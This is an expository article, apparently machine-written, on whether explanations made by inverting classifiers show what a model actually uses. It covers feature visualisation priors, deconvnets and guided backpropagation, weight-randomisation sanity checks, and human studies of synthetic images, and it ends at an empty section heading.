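# Whether explanations made by inverting a classifier show what the model actually uses

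## What inverting a classifier means, and when an explanation is faithful

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. Image classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes, such as "bell pepper" and "volcano". A language model is also a classifier, since at each step it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets a classifier's weights, often many millions of them, so the people who build it often do not know which properties of an input its scores depend on.

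Inversion is a family of explanation methods that try to find out what a classifier uses by running it backwards. They start from a value inside the classifier, or from one of its scores, and produce a picture or a sentence that a person can read. This helps because most readers can't interpret a row of numbers but can recognize a picture of a bird. However, the procedure can produce that picture for reasons that have little to do with the classifier.

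### From an input to a score

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, write a model as two functions in sequence:

ŷ = c(h(x))

The encoder h turns the input x into a vector, and the scoring head c turns that vector into a prediction ŷ. The encoder consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before it. A unit is one component of a layer, such as a neuron. Its activation is the number it takes for a given input, and a layer's activation is the vector of its units' activations. For each class, the scoring head often just multiplies each number in the encoder's final vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

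Nothing about this forward direction is ambiguous, since a given input fixes the activations and the scores. The backward direction is another matter.

### Why there is no single way back

Many inputs can share one activation. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the set of all inputs with the same activation its pre-image, and they name two operations that make this set large. The ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0. Subsampling keeps the values at some positions and drops the rest. Once two inputs give the same vector at one layer, they also give the same vector at every later layer, so the pre-images can only stay the same or grow from layer to layer.

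A classifier can give the same output for very different images. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed pictures of quite different things for which an ImageNet classifier gave exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) had earlier recovered five different images from the 1,000 scores for one photograph, all practically equivalent for the model. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) adjusted white noise until its activations at a chosen stage of a network nearly matched those of a photograph. The networks put the resulting images in the same class as the photograph, but many of them looked like noise to people. People who sorted the images into 16 categories did worse when the matched stage was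 later, and hardly better than chance at the latest stages.

This is compatible with an older finding that may seem to conflict with it. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to rebuild images from activations, and it recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Both noise and a recognisable scene can fit the same activations or probabilities, but a network that has learned from photographs will produce something photograph-like. Its pictures are still blurry because, as *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) explains, such a network averages all the reconstructions that would fit.

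The prior is whatever selects one readable answer from the many that fit. It may be a simple preference for smooth images or a large generative model. Every inversion of a many-to-one mapping has a prior, including inversions that start from noise and stop at the first match.

Language models are a partial exception. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the standard design for text generation, with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact text from the states at every position, working from left to right and trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. There is one correct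 answer, and the difficulty, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), is computing it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output distributions, with the caveat that real models store numbers at finite precision.

The theorem is of limited help because it concerns the full state, and the ambiguity returns when an explanation starts from a single unit or score. More importantly, a perfect inverse recovers the prompt but does not show which parts of it the model used.

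### Inverting to a picture

Suppose first that there is an activation to match. Mahendran and Vedaldi write Φ(x) for the activation that image x produces and Φ₀ for the target, and look for

x* = argmin [ ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x) ]

The first term is the mismatch between the two activations. The second, the regularisation term, expresses the prior. R(x) is large for images unlike natural photographs, and λ sets its weight. The paper's choices for R include total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches.

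Activation maximisation needs no target. It looks for an input that makes a chosen unit or class score as large as possible. In the notation of Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with a(x) for the activation of the unit,

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

The procedure usually starts from a random image. At each step, it computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, then adjusts the pixels to raise the activation while lowering R. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The resulting picture is called a feature visualisation.

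The resulting image depends heavily on R. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" score of an ImageNet classifier with no prior, they got a high-frequency pattern that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would. Hand-made priors gave recognisable pieces of pepper scattered about the image. A generator network trained to produce ImageNet-like pictures gave much more natural images. Today's strongest image priors are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model as the prior and formalises the trade-off between staying close to natural images and activating the unit.

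Better pictures bring a new worry, which Nguyen and colleagues state themselves: with a powerful prior it is unclear whether a visual feature comes from the prior or from the network under study. Each step adds a push towards a higher activation to a push towards a more realistic image, and the finished picture does not show which push produced which part. (There are also theorems that limit what a maximum can reveal about a unit in the first place.)

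Some of what these feature visualisations show does come from the classifier, though we still need to determine which part. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, as a programming bug might swap them, and its visualisations came out in the swapped colours. A prior for realistic photographs would be unlikely to produce those colours.

### Inverting to words

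A method can explain a classifier in words by matching existing phrases or by writing new text. Matching usually relies on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space so that their similarity can be computed. The method searches a list of phrases for the one closest to a set of images, or to an activation that has been mapped into CLIP's space. But CLIP, like the classifier, learned its associations from data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports that the image encoders of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a similar model, remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and their backgrounds. If CLIP supplies the word "bird" for a unit that responds to water, the association between birds and water may come from CLIP rather than from the classifier.

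When the explanation is text, a language model writes it. In natural language autoencoders, a method from 2026, one copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the two activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this goal does not require readable English. The descriptions are readable because the model is first trained on summaries by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and then penalized for drifting from the resulting style. This training and penalty serve the same purpose as smoothness and realism constraints do for pictures. A language model can also confabulate, adding a specific, fluent claim that nothing in the input or the activation supports.

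### A worked example

Imagine a classifier for waterbirds whose encoder outputs just two numbers, each between 0 and 1. The number x₁ measures how clearly the image shows a beak, and x₂ how clearly it shows water. The score for "waterbird" is

s = 0·x₁ + 2·x₂ = 2x₂

Working backwards from a score of 2, we can infer that x₂ = 1, but we can't infer anything about x₁, which could be 0, 0.3 or 1, for example.

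A prior has to fill the gap. Let it come from photographs in which beaks and water occur together, and let the penalty be R = (x₁ − x₂)², which is zero when both are present or both absent. The four extreme cases then look like this:

| Beak x₁ | Water x₂ | Score 2x₂ | Penalty R | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

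Activation maximisation picks the last row, which is still the best choice when values between those in the table are allowed. The picture shows a beak and water, and a captioning model would presumably write "a bird's beak above water". But changing x₁ never changes the classifier's score, so the beak comes entirely from R. If the prior came from a world where beaks appear only on dry land, such as R = (x₁ + x₂ − 1)², inverting the same classifier would produce water without a beak.

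Setting x₁ to 0 while leaving x₂ at 1 exposes the error, because the score stays at 2. The picture with the beak does get the highest score, but nearly any reader would wrongly conclude from it that the beak helped.

Real classifiers come close to this. Waterbirds is a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In its training images, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a classifier on such images. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, and 93.7% on the same kind of birds against plain grey. When every training image had the matching background, the two figures were 38.4% and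 94%.

So the encoder had learned what the birds look like, but the head gave the background too much weight. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images without the correlation, fixed much of this problem. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the scores were roughly a bird term plus a background term, much as in the formula above, though in their classifier the weight on the bird was clearly not zero.

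### Faithful or only plausible

The beak in the caption is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard statement of this distinction. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility similarly, as being convincing regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was right.

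Inversion makes it especially easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. The prior has learned that beaks go with water. If it adds a beak that the classifier doesn't use, the mistake makes the explanation more convincing, because the reader also associates beaks with water.

For this reason, asking people whether an explanation looks right does little good. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such judgements measure only plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They are nearly as wary of measuring whether an explanation helps people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they would learn nothing about which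 words mattered to the model.

The phrase "true reasoning process" is vague, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask what it could mean for a model to have one. For most purposes here, it is enough to call an explanation faithful to the degree that it shows what the computation actually uses. Faithfulness is a matter of degree because an explanation simplifies, and a simplification will fail for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and would rather ask for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

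### Present in the activation, or used by the model

In the worked example, the activation contains x₁, which is enough to tell with perfect accuracy whether the image shows a beak. But the head multiplies x₁ by zero, so the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, distinguishes the claim that a property "is encoded" from the claim that the model uses it.

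Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from context, uses the information that can be read from it. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from its last layer. Then they erased the directions the probes relied on and checked whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information did not change BERT's word prediction accuracy, which stayed at 94%. Fine-grained parts of speech were about as easy to read, at 89.5%, but erasing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Some of that drop came from the number of directions erased, since erasing as many random directions cut accuracy to 56%. The rest is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech to predict words. Across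 six properties, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much erasing it reduced word prediction accuracy.

The result for phrases concerns one layer, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT processes this information earlier. In other systems, too, what can be decoded differs from what is used. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the parts of the activation that correspond to the objects, but those parts no longer affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the corresponding parts flips the answer, although a probe finds little there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work in which the category of a seen object could be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted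 how people categorised it.

An inversion that starts from an activation can therefore show, at best, what the activation contains, not whether the model uses it.

### Five kinds of test

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so every test of it is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary between tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). Five kinds of test matter most for inversion, and the beak example illustrates what each can detect.

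Randomising the weights is the test that takes the least work. If an explanation hardly changes when random numbers replace the trained weights, it cannot depend on what the model learned. But a wrong explanation can still pass. If −1 and −1 replace the weights 0 and 2, the best picture shows neither beak nor water. The beak picture passes because it depends on the weights, even though the model gives the beak a weight of 0.

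Intervening means changing a feature of the input, or an activation, and observing what the model then does. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images for which a captioning model would output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the model's caption still mentioned one. Inversion had suggested that the model could mention a bird when the image contained none, and the intervention confirmed it. A negative result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged output after a removal does not prove that the model did not use the information, because a second copy or another pathway may have compensated for the loss.

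*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs, and compares predictions made with and without the explanation. The objection about the highlighted punctuation doesn't apply to this test, because the observer has to predict what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. But the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. On ordinary photographs, where beaks and water appear together, "it looks for beaks" would predict the scores rather well even if the model were using the water. Only photographs with a beak on dry land, or water without a beak, would show that the explanation is wrong.

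Recovering a known flaw means checking whether the method finds a fault that experimenters already know the classifier has, or have planted in it. Experimenters often use the Waterbirds dataset for this. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a tool for finding unexpected associations in models that combine images and text. It reports that the tool extracted "water", "ocean" and "trees" at high frequency without access to labels for bird or background. This is encouraging, but the pictures do contain these backgrounds, so the frequency of the words does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the backgrounds.

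Reconstructing the activation tests whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation it came from. Šekrst and Geld object that passing this test shows only that the description identifies the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. The worked example supports their objection. The caption "beak and water" is enough to rebuild x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 without error, so it passes the test even though the beak adds nothing to the score.

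## Pictures made by projecting activations back to pixels

Many inputs can produce the same activation, but anyone trying to explain an activation usually still has the photograph that produced it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used that photograph to help trace a single activation back through the layers to the pixels, with a method they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. The resulting pictures are crisp enough to show dog faces, keyboards and the legs of birds. In 2018 two groups of researchers found that much of the crispness in pictures of this kind comes from the photograph, and rather little from what the network has learned about the class.

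### Three ways back through a ReLU

The classifiers here are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, which goes through a ReLU. Some layers then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. To explain one activation, Zeiler and Fergus pass the photograph through the network, set all other activations in that layer to zero, and repeat three operations until they reach the pixels.

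Unpooling puts each value back where it came from. Max-pooling discards that position, so the method records it during the forward pass in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches. Rectifying applies the ReLU to the signal being projected back, because forward activations are never negative. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The switches come from one photograph, so the result resembles a small piece of it.

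In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a classifier without max-pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches to use and produced no sharp or recognisable structure for the higher layers. To fix this, they introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the deconvnet with the ordinary gradient. The gradient measures how fast the activation changes as each pixel changes, and backpropagation computes it by passing a signal down through the layers. The deconvnet and the gradient differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU.

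Let y be the number that entered a ReLU on the way up, g the signal that reaches it from above on the way down, and g′ the signal that continues towards the pixels. The bracket 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give the three rules in essentially this form:

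gradient: g′ = 1[y > 0] · g

deconvnet: g′ = 1[g > 0] · g

guided backpropagation: g′ = 1[y > 0] · 1[g > 0] · g

Some made-up numbers show the difference:

| y | g | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matters most. A negative g means that a higher value at this point would lower the activation under study. The gradient keeps this negative value, while the other two rules set it to zero. Springenberg and colleagues intended this, and it gives cleaner pictures, with or without switches, but the result is no longer a true gradient. Both rules also discard evidence against a class, which may be the main thing that distinguishes it from similar classes.

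Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation method, by contrast, uses only the target activation, not the photograph itself. Their longer study, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), found that several layers retain photographically accurate information about the image. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that inversion still recovers the image from early and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, after substantial perturbation of the activations. A detailed picture from optimisation can therefore be evidence that the detail was in the activation. A detailed picture from a deconvnet is weaker evidence even of this, because the detail can come from the switches.

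### Early support from occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus tested their pictures by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the activity of the feature map that responded most strongly. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the deconvnet picture, which is decent evidence that the picture shows the part of the photograph the map responds to. Pictures from an earlier classifier also revealed aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling an image too coarsely, so Zeiler and Fergus gave the first layer smaller filters and a smaller step between positions, and classification improved.

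The same experiment shows that a picture of a unit can show something other than what the classifier's decision depends on most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature map responded to faces, but the score for the correct class depended on the dog.

### Recovering the photograph

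Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to VGG-16, a smaller relative of VGG19. They started the backward pass from the class with the highest score, then from classes chosen at random. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation stayed almost the same. A picture that explains why the network answered "tabby" should change when the backward pass starts from a different class.

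Their explanation starts with a very simple network: one layer of filters, a ReLU and an output layer, with all weights drawn at random around zero. For one patch p of the image, guided backpropagation adds up, over all filters i,

max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ · p > 0]

where wᵢ is the filter and vᵢ the weight that connects it to the chosen class. Random filters point in all directions, but the bracket keeps only those that respond to the patch. On average these point towards the patch itself, since their components in every other direction cancel out. The class enters only through max(vᵢ, 0), which has the same positive average whichever class one picks. With enough filters, the sum for each patch looks like the patch, and together the patches give back the photograph. This network has learned nothing at all.

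The gradient uses vᵢ unchanged, so positive and negative values cancel and the result looks like noise. The deconvnet also produces noise here because its rule lacks the bracket. When Nie and colleagues add max-pooling, the photograph reappears, because the switches mostly select positions where the filter responded, which has nearly the same effect as the bracket.

Small filters make this work at realistic sizes. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1 on a colour image. When every hidden unit took the whole image as input, even 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 local filters.

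The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Nie and colleagues propose that trained filters let some patches through, such as those with edges, and block others, so that every class receives much the same partial copy of the photograph. Some of their evidence is weak, as it consists of weight histograms from two randomly picked units. Their experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, gradient maps for two random classes differed much more than the corresponding pictures from either of the other methods. Nie and colleagues also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that the classifier labeled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the other two pictures hardly changed.

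So the photograph supplies the information that the activation leaves out, as a prior does in optimisation. Information from the photograph is unusually persuasive, because a reader who compares the picture with the photograph will always find that they agree.

### Replacing the trained weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for any method that marks how much each pixel matters to a score. The main version replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and computes a new map after each step. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The models tested included Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. Other researchers later devised a sanity check for feature visualisations.

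They compared each new map with the original using four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, computed with and without the signs of the values, which measure how closely the maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth is the correlation between histograms of the edge directions in the two maps.

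When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, the gradient map changed, and so did the map from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. The guided backpropagation map did not change, however much of the network they randomised. For example, a model that estimates age from X-rays of children's bones gave practically the same guided backpropagation map with trained weights and with entirely random ones. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and similarity measures that ignore sign stayed high, but the signed correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost at once.

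Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on shuffled labels until the models had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a model has learned nothing general about how to recognise a zero, but guided backpropagation marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that involves no model.

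Pictures made by guided backpropagation depend slightly on a network's early filters, but hardly at all on the layers that turn features into class scores. Nie and colleagues found that a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, whereas a trained one dropped some of the background. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the picture, while randomising the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, therefore slightly overstates the case when it repeats the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters.

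### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task alone can make a method fail a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a random network may yield a map that highlights the digit, and that map should then look like the trained network's. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from the trained classifier marked only the espresso, while maps from a random network marked both halves. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both gave this result.

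Yona and Greenfeld argue from example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the model. They fit better with the claim that it partially recovers the image. Training affects which patches of the image appear in the map, and in this task it presumably taught the network to block the baboon. The experiment doesn't show that the map changes when it is computed for a different class on the same network.

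Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found fault with the similarity measure and with the order of randomisation. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which brings the score close to zero, and in this test a low score is a good one. Gradient maps are noisy, so they gain an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

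Randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no output layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If a unit has random weights and two equally large groups of inputs, one at least ten times as active as the other, the weak group will exceed a positive contribution from the strong one at most about 3% of the time, by Binder and colleagues' formula. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its class scores still correlated with the original scores.

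Binder and colleagues' doubts began with a conflict between two tests. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation identified influential regions substantially better than the gradient did, although it does worse under randomisation. This counts in its favour, but perhaps less than it seems to, because blurring removes edges and texture. A plain map of the object's edges might therefore also do well, and the comparison included no edge detector. Binder and colleagues concede that the outcome depends on how the image is altered.

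The details of the randomisation matter too: *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results vary with the technique used. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. Gradient maps then do worse, as the argument about noise predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise of this kind seems to explain a small part of the differences. The other version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and computes

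q = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

where H is the entropy of the values in a map, a measure of how disordered they are. A positive q means that the map became more disordered, which is what Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful method.

### What a pass and a failure establish

A map that fails the randomisation test looks much the same, on these images and by this measure, whether or not the network has its trained weights, so it is unsuitable for finding out what the network learned. This inference is weak if only the top layers are random, or if both networks ought to highlight the same object. It is stronger after full randomisation and when the result holds across several tasks. Guided backpropagation fails on ordinary ImageNet photographs but passes on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, so its pictures are best regarded as poor evidence about why a network chose one class over another.

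A pass shows only that randomising the weights changed the map. A method that output new random noise on every run would also pass, with excellent scores. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has an effect, but reject it as a way to rank methods. Some researchers still infer more from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the top-down test to the maps of a new image classifier, found low similarity, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Supporting that conclusion would require altering those regions and checking whether the class score changes.

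## Whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit responds to

Several groups have tested whether people can learn from an explanation, which randomising a network's weights does not test. They measured what people can predict about a unit with the help of synthetic images made by activation maximisation. A participant studies images that strongly activate a unit, then says which of two new images will activate it more. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

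Most of these experiments use a method that Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2017. Its prior is fairly weak. It discourages fine-grained noise and looks for images that still activate the unit after small shifts, rotations and changes of scale. It uses no generative model, so nothing in the images comes from another network, though a reader may still learn little from them.

### Choosing between two photographs

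Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used Inception V1, an older ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and treated each feature map as one unit by averaging its activation over the image. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants chose the photograph they expected to activate the unit strongly, then learned whether they were right.

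The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had meant only as a simple baseline. Accuracy was close to 50% with no references. Photographs also made participants more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to about 64% with synthetic images and about 73% with photographs.

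Synthetic images help people predict what a unit responds to, but photographs help more. This held across most layers, and even for units whose synthetic images look especially clear. Experts did no better than lay people, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

People in the experiment chose between two photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images consider it a strength that these images need not look natural, since this supposedly lets them capture more precisely what a unit responds to. If that were right, the strength should have appeared in this experiment.

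This is a good reply about usefulness, but it doesn't explain why photographs help. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Nine photographs of dogs make it easy to choose a dog over a bridge, even if the participant hasn't noticed the eyes. A synthetic image of nothing but eyes would describe the unit more accurately but might well help less. One remedy is to make the two options equally similar to a known example. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes such a test for 50 units of Inception V1. Both options resemble the example about equally closely, by the network's own measure, but the right one activates the unit strongly, while the wrong one, a piece of a photograph, doesn't activate it at all. Another remedy is to use the same photograph twice.

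### Choosing between two occlusions

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took the second approach in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Both copies of a dog photograph, for example, show the same dog, so participants need to know which part of the dog or its surroundings activates the unit.

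This is closer to a causal test, because the participant predicts the result of an intervention. In ordinary photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always come with dogs' faces, so covering the eyes can show which of the two matters when looking at more photographs may not. Synthetic images should do well here if, as their supporters believe, they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies it.

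The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the first two authors of the paper. The units came from nine layers of Inception V1. Each crowdworker saw one of five kinds of reference:

- synthetic images
- photographs
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that matters most to the unit
- no references at all

Accuracy was about 68% with synthetic images, 60% with no references, and 66% to 67% with the other three kinds of reference. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. The experts, who had designed the task, were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers.

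Photographs no longer had a large advantage over synthetic images, but synthetic images were not more helpful than photographs either. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the older test with crowdworkers and again found photographs more helpful, so the change probably comes more from the new task than from the new participants. The blurred photographs are the most puzzling case because they show which patch is important, yet people were no more accurate with them. Perhaps many of these units respond to something people find hard to recognise in a new image, however well the reference images show it.

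Several baselines show how well someone could predict the answer without knowing anything about the unit. The centre baseline picks the copy whose square lies further from the middle of the image, since photographers tend to put important things in the middle. The object baseline picks the copy that leaves the main object more visible, as judged by three of the authors. The variance baseline picks the copy whose square covers the flatter region, such as sky. The saliency baseline picks the copy that hides the less eye-catching region, according to a model of where people look.

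The object and variance baselines did best, at about 63% each. A strategy that ignores the unit therefore gets 13 of the roughly 18 points that participants scored above the 50% chance level, which leaves about 5 that could be due to the synthetic images. Participants' individual choices agreed most with the saliency baseline, so they may partly have been assuming that whatever catches a person's eye also activates the unit. Their choices agreed least with the centre baseline, so they were not simply favouring the middle of the picture.

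Performance also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but clearly worse than chance on a unit in an early layer. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Larger and more accurate models

Inception V1 is small by later standards. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task to test whether better classifiers have units that people find easier to understand. Their nine models had between 6.8 and 89 million parameters, and the training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

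People's predictions from photographs were around 80% accurate for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than Inception V1. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but had no visible relation to how accurate those predictions were. With synthetic images, people seemed to do worse on the more accurate models. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images on every model where the study compared the two, including one trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. That training made the synthetic images more helpful, as earlier work had suggested it would, but photographs still helped much more.

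A later control experiment casts doubt on the finer comparisons. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the photograph version for two of the models, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's activation range. These give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so participants should then have dropped to 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

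This is because participants can answer by elimination. If the weakly activating references all show corn, and one of the two options shows corn, the other option is probably right, even if the participant has no idea what the unit detects. This shortcut helped more for ResNet-50, so the raw scores exaggerate how well people understood it. In the 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own baseline, while ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own.

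Colin and colleagues still reach a similar conclusion about progress, using different tasks. They compared six vision transformers and found that the four from large-scale pretraining were generally harder to interpret than a model of the same size trained on labelled images. They found no significant relation between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy, but with only six models they could have detected only a very strong one.

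### Photographs with less extreme activations

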